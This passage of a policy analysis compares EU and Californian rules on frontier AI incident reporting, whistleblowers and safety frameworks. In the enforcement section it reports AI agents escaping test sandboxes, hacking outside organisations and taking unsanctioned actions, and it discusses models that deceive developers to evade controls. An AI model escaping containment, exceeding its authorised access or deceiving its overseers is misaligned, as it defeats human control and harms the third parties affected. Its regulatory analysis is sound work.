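The documentation that companies give the EU may do little for governments elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere while giving full documentation only to Europe, at little extra cost. It also cites the opposing view that signatories will follow the code's safety measures worldwide because those measures apply to the model itself. Both could be right, since every customer gets the safeguards built into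 a model even if only the EU receives the confidential reports about it.

### Reporting serious incidents

A company that signed the safety chapter must send the AI Office an initial report when its model's involvement leads, directly or indirectly, to a serious incident. It must also report if it suspects such a link with reasonable likelihood. The deadline runs from the day it learns that its model was involved:

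- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights, even if the model itself copied them out;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

In the initial report, the company identifies the harm, the victims, the model involved and the chain of events, and describes its response. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is a mild version of the protection that made pilots willing to report their mistakes. In November 2025 the Commission published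 a template for the reports, which it said would make them more consistent (MLex, 2025).

Companies must look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and tell users and other businesses how to report problems. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an AI safety organisation, used these duties as a benchmark in an indicator on how companies report incidents to governments.

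Unlike SB 53, the code lists the theft of a model's weights as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. But the AI Act's definitions take priority over the code's wording, and the Act's definition of a serious incident, as Sidhu and colleagues set it out, does not mention cybersecurity. If a stolen model had not yet hurt anyone, the company could argue that it had nothing to report. The AI Office could reply that the drafters listed weight theft explicitly, and that under the code's own terms it should be interpreted in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk.

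SB 53 also covers deception by models, which the code does not include as a reporting category. Californian developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. This doesn't apply to deception in a test designed to provoke it.

The code doesn't require companies to report near misses individually either, but a near miss can still reach the AI Office indirectly. If it materially undermines the company's case that a model's risks are acceptable, the company must revise the model report and send the office the new version. A weakness is that the company decides whether the near miss meets that test, but SB 53 has no similar route.

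Harms that accumulate gradually are harder to fit into rules like these. Gomez and colleagues give the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which generated about 6,700 non-consensual images per hour at the peak of one episode. Each image might rank as a moderate harm, but together they were severe. They also cite OpenAI figures suggesting that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Neither case has a clear beginning or end, so a reporting deadline set in days is hard to apply. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing banks' method of monitoring fraud continuously and issuing an alert when losses exceed an agreed level.

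They also doubt that companies can apply the fundamental rights category. A developer would first have to list every relevant legal obligation, decide what would breach each one, and work out how a breach would show up in its data. This category may therefore produce the fewest reports, even though it matters most to people concerned about discrimination or privacy.

### Staff who raise concerns

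The code's protection for staff is weaker than its reporting rules. Companies commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture", and the code gives seven examples of what might indicate one. They include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks and reasonably believes it to be true. These are examples rather than separate commitments, so a company that didn't follow them could still argue on other grounds that it has a healthy culture.

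The wording covers anyone who learned the information through work for the company, so it could include the contractors whom SB 53 leaves out. Staff have to rely on the EU's Whistleblower Directive and national laws for enforceable rights. The chairs and vice-chairs considered these protections insufficient for AI and asked the AI Office to set up a channel for anonymous reports, which it later did.

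### Which risks companies must assess

Signatories must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

SB 53 covers similar ground to the first three but has no equivalent of the fourth, manipulation. The code's definition of manipulation mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, which addresses a concern of rights-minded people that California's law does not.

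Companies have more discretion over other risks. They must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and sexual images of children. Companies then decide which risks count as systemic. To qualify, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, affect the EU market significantly and be able to spread widely. Discrimination does not easily meet the first condition, because a weak model can be just as biased as a strong one. A company could therefore honestly conclude that bias in its model is a real harm but not a systemic risk.

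For people worried about catastrophe, this is a sensible way to focus scarce expertise. The chairs and vice-chairs, who included Bengio, called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world", though they were judging their own work. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, considered it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models, and thought it might influence standards elsewhere.

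Rights-minded critics have a strong argument that the AI Act promised more than the code delivers. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four risks that companies must always assess, although the code doesn't give them equal status. A rights organisation wanting to challenge a company's decision to leave discrimination out of its risk assessment would struggle to find out about that decision, because the reasoning is in a report that the company may never publish.

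The drafts had become more flexible in another way. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, compared with ten in the final safety chapter, though the reduction may partly reflect the merging of overlapping commitments. The third draft, published in March, also contained no numerical performance indicators and warned readers not to expect any in the final text. Without them, officials have fewer fixed measures for comparing companies, which was also a weakness of SB 53.

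### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August 2026 the Commission depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Next Web reported that the Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, and that Anthropic had declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

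The AI Office can now demand information and access to models, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a company with $500 million in sales, about the smallest that faces all of SB 53's duties, the maximum fine would be $15 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California, and the gap widens as sales grow. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

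The office may not have enough people to use these powers fully. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The chairs and vice-chairs had wanted 100 people in its safety unit, higher pay for technical experts and a team to follow new developments at the frontier.

Enforcement also carries political risks. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law. Schwab and colleagues discuss policy writer Anton Leicht's argument that the EU's enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. Among the twenty jurisdictions they studied, which exclude the United States and China, they found no other that legally obliges model developers to evaluate their models, so none of the others has an equivalent duty to rely on if the EU backs down.

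#### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The reporting duties faced their first test in the summer of 2026. During the companies' own testing, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, the Commission was in talks with both companies, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

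The Commission then sent formal requests for information to several developers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in September that the Commission had not named the recipients and had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the EU's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). That day she also told the AI Act's scientific panel that the Commission had asked developers, among other things, whether they ran their models in environments the models could not break out of.

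On 14 October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the subjects of an investigation. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The Office's power to demand missing details is a clear advantage over a law that relies on publication. California's emergency office can review an incident report, but SB 53 gives it no comparable power.

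Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission had wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they affected any organisation based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, as of 6 December, the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The public has not seen those replies, so it can't judge whether the Commission is moving slowly or has good reason to wait.

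#### The research exemption

The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Commission has no power over the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The code supports the Commission's reading. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, committing themselves to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release, and to isolate models so that they can't copy themselves out. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, and the companies could argue that they accepted those commitments only to meet duties that the Act does impose.

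The dispute is over whether testing a model that a company intends to sell is research or part of making the product. The second reading seems more natural, because the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, and it would be odd to require a test but exclude what happens during it. The companies' lawyers could respond that the duty to evaluate begins only when a model reaches the market, so accidents before then fall outside it.

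A broad exemption would leave a large gap. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people across ten evaluation runs. Developers often test models with fewer safeguards than customers get, to find out what they can do, so some of the most dangerous failures may happen before release. If the exemption covers those tests, the Commission's best chance of acting would come only after the model was on sale.

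## Whistleblower protection for AI employees, 2024 to 2026

When a model fails dangerously during testing, the developer's employees may be the only people who see it. SB 53 gives its fullest protection to safety staff who report a possible catastrophe to the right person. Its transparency rules may help protect more employees. They make it illegal for a company to break some of its safety promises, and an older California law already protects any employee who reports illegal conduct.

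### Dangers that break no law

California's general whistleblower law protects employees in every industry from retaliation if they reasonably believe their employer broke a law and report it to a government agency, or to a manager or colleague with the authority to deal with it. Before SB 53, the law did little for someone worried about a frontier model. No California statute required developers to test whether a model could help build a biological weapon, so an employee who revealed that the company had skipped the test might have had no violation to report.

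*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, signed by 13 people in June 2024, complained that ordinary whistleblower protections covered illegal activity, while governments did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried the signatories.

Contracts also kept people quiet. That September, William Saunders, who had signed the letter after resigning from OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing that departing employees would "lose all the equity" they held unless they promised not to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret, the San Francisco Public Press reported. OpenAI had dropped these terms from its exit agreements in May 2024, after the news site Vox exposed them.

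The signatories asked AI companies to pledge to support open criticism and stop using agreements that barred criticism over risks. The companies would also give staff an anonymous way to reach their boards, regulators and independent experts, and would not punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

People could object to the exit agreements whatever they thought about superintelligence. Lawyers interested in accountability had already argued for whistleblowing on other grounds. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the Berkeley law professor Sonia Katyal wrote that trade secrecy stops outsiders from finding discrimination in companies' algorithms, and proposed whistleblower protection as one way to get that information from insiders. Her examples include Christopher Wylie, who risked liability for breaking non-disclosure agreements when he revealed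 that Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles. US federal inquiries followed his disclosure.

Both camps therefore wanted insiders to speak, but the gap in the law mattered more to people worried about catastrophe. General law often protected employees who reported discrimination, since many kinds of it are already illegal, but it usually did not protect those who warned that a new model was too dangerous to release.

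### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 added a whistleblower chapter to California's Labor Code. It protects a "covered employee", someone at a frontier developer whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the company may not punish such a person for reporting either of two things, or use a policy or contract to prevent the report:

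- the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk;
- the company has broken SB 53's rules on transparency and incident reporting.

The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and the term might not include members of Congress.

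The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" the report, so the law still protects a report based on an honest and sensible mistake. But the danger has to be specific, and the risk has to meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an assessment by the Institute for Law & AI, notes that a risk of 49 deaths does not qualify, and that a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents might not either. It also notes that SB 53's definition excludes a large cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help, because it covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

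SB 53's transparency rules apply to frontier models, but its whistleblower chapter covers more. The Labor Code definitions reproduced by FindLaw refer to any foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model of any size. A covered employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic risk from one of the company's smaller models.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel where covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that it does not share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

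This channel could solve a problem without involving the state, and it makes it harder for directors to say later that nobody told them. It has two weaknesses. LawAI points out that a company could probably identify who wrote a report, since few people can use the channel and the law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying. An employee also needs only "good faith" to use the channel but reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation, so someone who reports a sincere but poorly founded worry and is identified may have no claim under SB 53.

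If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company then has to prove, by the much higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have made the same decision anyway. A court can quickly order the company to stop, and the order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

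The financial penalties are weaker. SB 53's $1 million penalty does not apply to retaliation, so the state can impose only the Labor Code's ordinary fine of up to $10,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about eleven minutes. LawAI expects employees to be able to win damages as well, which could cost the company far more. Sophie Luskin, a technology policy researcher at Princeton, is less sure. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), she notes that the whistleblower chapter does not mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and predicts long court disputes over what a successful employee can recover.

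### A safety evaluator, an engineer and a contractor

Suppose a developer's safety evaluator finds that a new model gives expert-level help with making a nerve agent, but managers decide to release it. The evaluator is clearly a covered employee and can tell the Attorney General before anyone is hurt. Detailed test results would help show reasonable cause. If the company's published framework promised safeguards for a model this capable, the evaluator could instead report that the company was breaking its framework, which would be easier because it does not require estimating how many people might die. The evaluator would still take a serious risk by giving the same results to a journalist or a research group, because SB 53 does not protect disclosures to either.

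An engineer who maintains training software might learn that the company's public safety report describes a test that nobody ran. The engineer is probably not a covered employee, but SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The general whistleblower law therefore protects the engineer for telling any government agency, including Cal OES. LawAI considers this important because any employee can, for the first time, correct a company's false account of its safety work, though only by telling the authorities. The same protection applies when an employee tells an agency that a company failed to report a critical safety incident or ignored its own framework.

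The engineer has less protection if the company has broken no rule. A framework might promise only "appropriate" safeguards, and the engineer might believe that the ones in place would not stop a determined terrorist. SB 53 protects only a "covered employee" who reports such a danger. LawAI thinks courts could interpret "covered employee" broadly enough to include most staff whose work relates to safety, and perhaps anyone responsible for information security. Courts could also limit it to the team that handles catastrophic risks. The engineer would have to decide whether to speak before knowing how a court would interpret the term.

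A contractor hired to test the model might make the same discovery as the evaluator, but neither SB 53 nor the general law protects contractors, even when they report a clear violation. The contractor could tell a covered employee, who could then report it, but the company could still end the contract. A contractor who works full-time for one developer on a long contract might persuade a court that they are legally an employee. Outside evaluation firms have no protection either, even when they help a government investigation.

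### Is the protection an illusion?

Several groups that had supported SB 53 were disappointed with the final whistleblower rules. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described an earlier version as protecting employees in general if they reported a "critical risk". Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that narrowing the range of protected employees threatened transparency and accountability. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that if this were the only AI safety law California ever passed, it would be "nowhere near good enough".

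The Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, and found that those laws protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. California's health care law covers patients as well as workers. SB 53 protects fewer people than any of these laws. Bommasani and colleagues had noted that most existing whistleblower laws apply to all of an organisation's employees, so SB 53's limit on who can report a danger is unusual.

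SB 53 protects covered employees who warn of a danger from catastrophic risk before harm occurs, and the Public Press was wrong to say otherwise. The confusion comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly covers events that have already hurt someone. That definition determines which events a company must report and which jobs make someone a covered employee. It does not limit what a covered employee can report, because the law protects warnings separately. Luskin's article has a similar problem when it suggests that a concern must result in one of these incidents before an employee can report it.

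Rosenberg's better argument was that a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to show that a risk could cause that much damage. This overstates the difficulty, because the law requires reasonable cause rather than proof. But that distinction may not reassure an employee deciding whether to risk a career. LawAI also worries that the threshold will discourage people from reporting, because the risks are new and nobody can calculate them precisely.

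Some employees may not know whether the law applies to their employer. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. Other companies may have passed the computing threshold without saying so.

Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrower rules. Its vice president of political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, told the Public Press that AI companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity, and that protecting too many people would lead some to use the law unfairly. But SB 53 protects reports only to officials and people inside the company, not to the press, and California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law. Letting more employees talk to the Attorney General would therefore have put few trade secrets at risk.

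The law gives some confidentiality to whistleblowers who go outside the company, although critics have also said that it gives none. Covered employees can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review. The Attorney General may later pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and SB 53 does not require removing the employee's name first.

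The Attorney General's power to act on a warning is also unclear. LawAI points out that the office has no clear mandate to act if the company has broken no law, that Cal OES cannot force a company to change its behaviour, and that no federal agency has established authority over these risks. An employee who reports a violation gives the Attorney General grounds for a lawsuit, but one who reports a lawful danger may only make officials aware of it. Such a report reveals something outsiders didn't know, as outcome-minded supporters hoped, but perhaps nobody can use it to stop the release.

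### Broader protection in New York and Europe

New York will rely on its existing general whistleblower law to protect AI employees. That law covers contractors and protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. New York's separate AI law is only slightly stricter than California's, but AI workers in New York have much broader whistleblower protection than those in California.

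The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers contractors, former staff, job applicants, and relatives who could face retaliation in their own jobs. LawAI thinks protecting relatives would be useful in the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have not acted on their report in time or when the public is in imminent danger.

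The directive protects only reports about breaches of EU law. This limit seems similar to the gap that SB 53 tried to fill, but it matters less in Europe because the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce their risks. An employee who believes that a company is releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards can usually report that as a breach. Direct safety rules therefore broaden whistleblower protection even without changes to the whistleblower law.

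The EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports about the AI Act only since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online tool that lets people send encrypted reports in any official EU language and answer officials' questions without giving their names. A researcher in San Francisco can use the tool, but would probably struggle to get a European court to reverse a dismissal in California.

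US Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. According to Luskin, the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors across the AI sector who report a security vulnerability or violation in good faith. They would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. The bill would also bar companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration, which SB 53 allows.

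| | SB 53 | New York's general law | EU directive | Federal bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Former employees | Not mentioned | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Dangers that break no law | Covered employees can report catastrophic risks | Employees and contractors can report substantial and specific dangers | Not covered | Covered |

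### What employees have exposed in other industries

Research on corporate fraud suggests that employees are an important source of information, though far from the only one. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

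Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. The Act applies especially often in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds in the study and 14% of the others. Health care may differ in other ways too, but the gap is large.

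Congress extended whistleblower rewards to securities fraud in 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, estimated that the programme made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely at the companies it affected most. This estimate matters more to outcome-minded people than the number of tips, because it suggests that some companies behaved better when their staff had a reason to report them.

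SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, and copying the securities programme would not help much. That programme pays only when penalties exceed $1 million, which is the most SB 53 allows for a single violation. Even if one violation did qualify, a 30% share of the maximum penalty would be $300,000, while Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Rewards large enough to matter to senior AI staff would require much higher penalties or separate public funding.

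The comparison with fraud is limited because fraud is illegal and leaves financial records, while an AI employee may be reporting a judgement about something that has not happened. Rewards could also encourage weak claims about risks that are hard to check. The evidence is therefore more useful for reports that a company lied about its testing or broke its framework than for warnings about what a model might do.

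### The departures of 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon posted on X that he was quitting Anthropic, after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such powerful systems.

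SB 53 would probably not have protected this statement. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so he may not have been a covered employee. He also made the statement to the public, and he was objecting to a race between companies rather than reporting a specific danger.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He said this while working there, which suggests Anthropic tolerates some blunt criticism, but it is weak evidence about how the company would treat a junior employee who disclosed confidential test results.

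David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches at OpenAI, left the company soon afterwards (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). In an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October, he criticised the company's habit of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear, which he said "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

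Robinson's job makes him much more likely than Coxon to be a covered employee under SB 53, but a broken culture is difficult to report under that law. The law works best for reports of a specific fact, such as a missing test or a false statement. Robinson thought the problem was the company's pace and attitude, which may produce many small failures without any single reportable violation. His essay also let the public hear from a person who had written the company's safety disclosures, which a report to the Attorney General could not have done.

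The clearest example of the law's limits came on 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). The three accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, and OpenAI defended the firings as a response to a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

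Early reports did not identify the organisation or the information, so outsiders could not judge whether sharing it was justified. The alleged disclosure would fall outside SB 53 even if the information showed a real danger, because a private safety group is not a permitted recipient. If the researchers had taken the same information to the Attorney General and been fired for it, they could have asked a court to make OpenAI prove that it had another reason for firing them. Safety researchers often trust outside specialists more than a state office with little AI expertise, but the law does not protect them if they go to those specialists instead.

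The public does not know whether anyone has used SB 53's protections. A successful confidential report might leave no public trace, while people who resign and publish their views are easy to count. In November 2026 California's Attorney General sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported. If an employee's report had helped start that case, the state could lawfully have kept the report secret.

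From January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised totals of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The totals will not include reports made only through the companies' internal channels, because those go to officers and directors, not the state.

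## What companies published in the first months of SB 53, January to June 2026

The state can enforce a company's safety framework, and an employee can report a breach of it, only if the framework makes commitments specific enough that a breach can be identified. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a new framework to comply with SB 53 and kept their older safety policies as separate documents. The first public accusation that a company had broken the law was about one line in OpenAI's older policy.

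### Legal frameworks and voluntary policies

On 19 December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic detailed how it would comply. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, loss of control, sabotage by AI systems, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, would remain voluntary and might go beyond the law or differ from it.

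OpenAI made a similar division on 28 May 2026, when it designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as both its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the European code. OpenAI (2026) called its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, which includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

OpenAI had a practical reason to write a new document. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's threshold is much lower, at just over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the new framework uses similar figures. The new framework also covers the manipulation of public opinion because the European code does, but OpenAI calls that part exploratory and sets no risk levels for it.

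But in the new framework, OpenAI promises less if a model becomes extremely dangerous. The older policy has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given a general goal. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards. The new framework repeats the definition almost word for word as "Tier 3" but omits the promise to halt. OpenAI says only that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and that it may approve further development when the risk is acceptable.

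This difference could matter in court because the Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking its frontier AI framework, and OpenAI has now said which document is its framework. If OpenAI ignored the promise to halt, it could argue that it had broken only a company policy. The state might reply that OpenAI describes the two documents as working together, and that the new one refers readers to the old one for how the company makes deployment decisions. The state could also argue that the promise had become a misleading statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk.

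### Two thresholds for automated research

OpenAI and Anthropic both watch for models that can greatly speed up AI research, because new dangers could then appear faster than people could deal with them. Their voluntary policies define the danger point differently. The table compares OpenAI's policy with the version of Anthropic's that took effect in February 2026, which Williams and Freund analysed for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

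| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early threshold | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None; Anthropic removed its earlier one |
| Response | Tighter security | None |
| Main threshold | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year |
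| Response | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Pursue the relevant goals in a published safety roadmap |

Anthropic's main threshold is met when research goes about twice as fast as in the past, and OpenAI's when it goes five times as fast. The baselines differ, but a model would probably reach Anthropic's threshold first. OpenAI promises a much stronger response, but might not have to act until the danger was greater. It also says it expects to revise the policy before any of its models reaches a Critical level, so it may remove the promise to halt before that promise ever applies.

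Outsiders would struggle to check either threshold because they would need to know how quickly research was progressing inside the company. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. SB 53 requires a company to describe its thresholds but doesn't say how an outsider could confirm that a model had crossed one.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A policy scored zero on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met in an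 exemplary way. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the scores were not low only because the standard was impossible to meet.

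The policies were weakest in some of the areas that matter most for enforcement. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. It was often unclear who could make the final decision to stop. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the policies were more useful to the companies as internal tools than to outsiders who wanted to hold the companies accountable.

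These scores measure what companies promised, whereas the 2024 index cited in the California experts' report measured how much they disclosed. A company could score well by promising tests that were badly designed or never run. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual technical report, although it had committed to sharing test results. A company with good private safeguards but a short public policy would score badly. The scoring also required judgement, and SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the policy of G42, the Abu Dhabi company that came third.

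Stelling and colleagues scored voluntary policies from before SB 53 took effect, so their study cannot show how the law changed the documents. Anthropic had published the framework that SB 53 requires by the time they finished, but they scored its older policy because it was "more comprehensive". If the required framework is less comprehensive, the state can enforce less than Anthropic has promised in public.

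The Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly AI Safety Index covers more of what companies do, including safety research and the reports they publish with models. This helps to explain why it ranks Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI put them almost level. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported the latest edition's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger levels. A high grade on the index doesn't mean that a company has made enforceable promises.

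### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, the level below Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definite evidence that the model had reached this level. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests and OpenAI could not rule out that it was that capable.

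For a model at this level, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 10 February that The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. The group argued that SB 53 had made the requirement legally binding.

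OpenAI replied that it had followed the law and that the group had misread the policy. It said the policy required the safeguards only for models that combined High cybersecurity capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had already conceded in the system card published with the model that the wording was "ambiguous", and had promised to clarify it in future versions.

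The policy's text partly supports OpenAI. The same row of the table describes a model that also has long-range autonomy and could get past the controls on its activity, which would make every other risk harder to manage. But this passage only explains the danger, and the list of required safeguards next to it does not mention autonomy.

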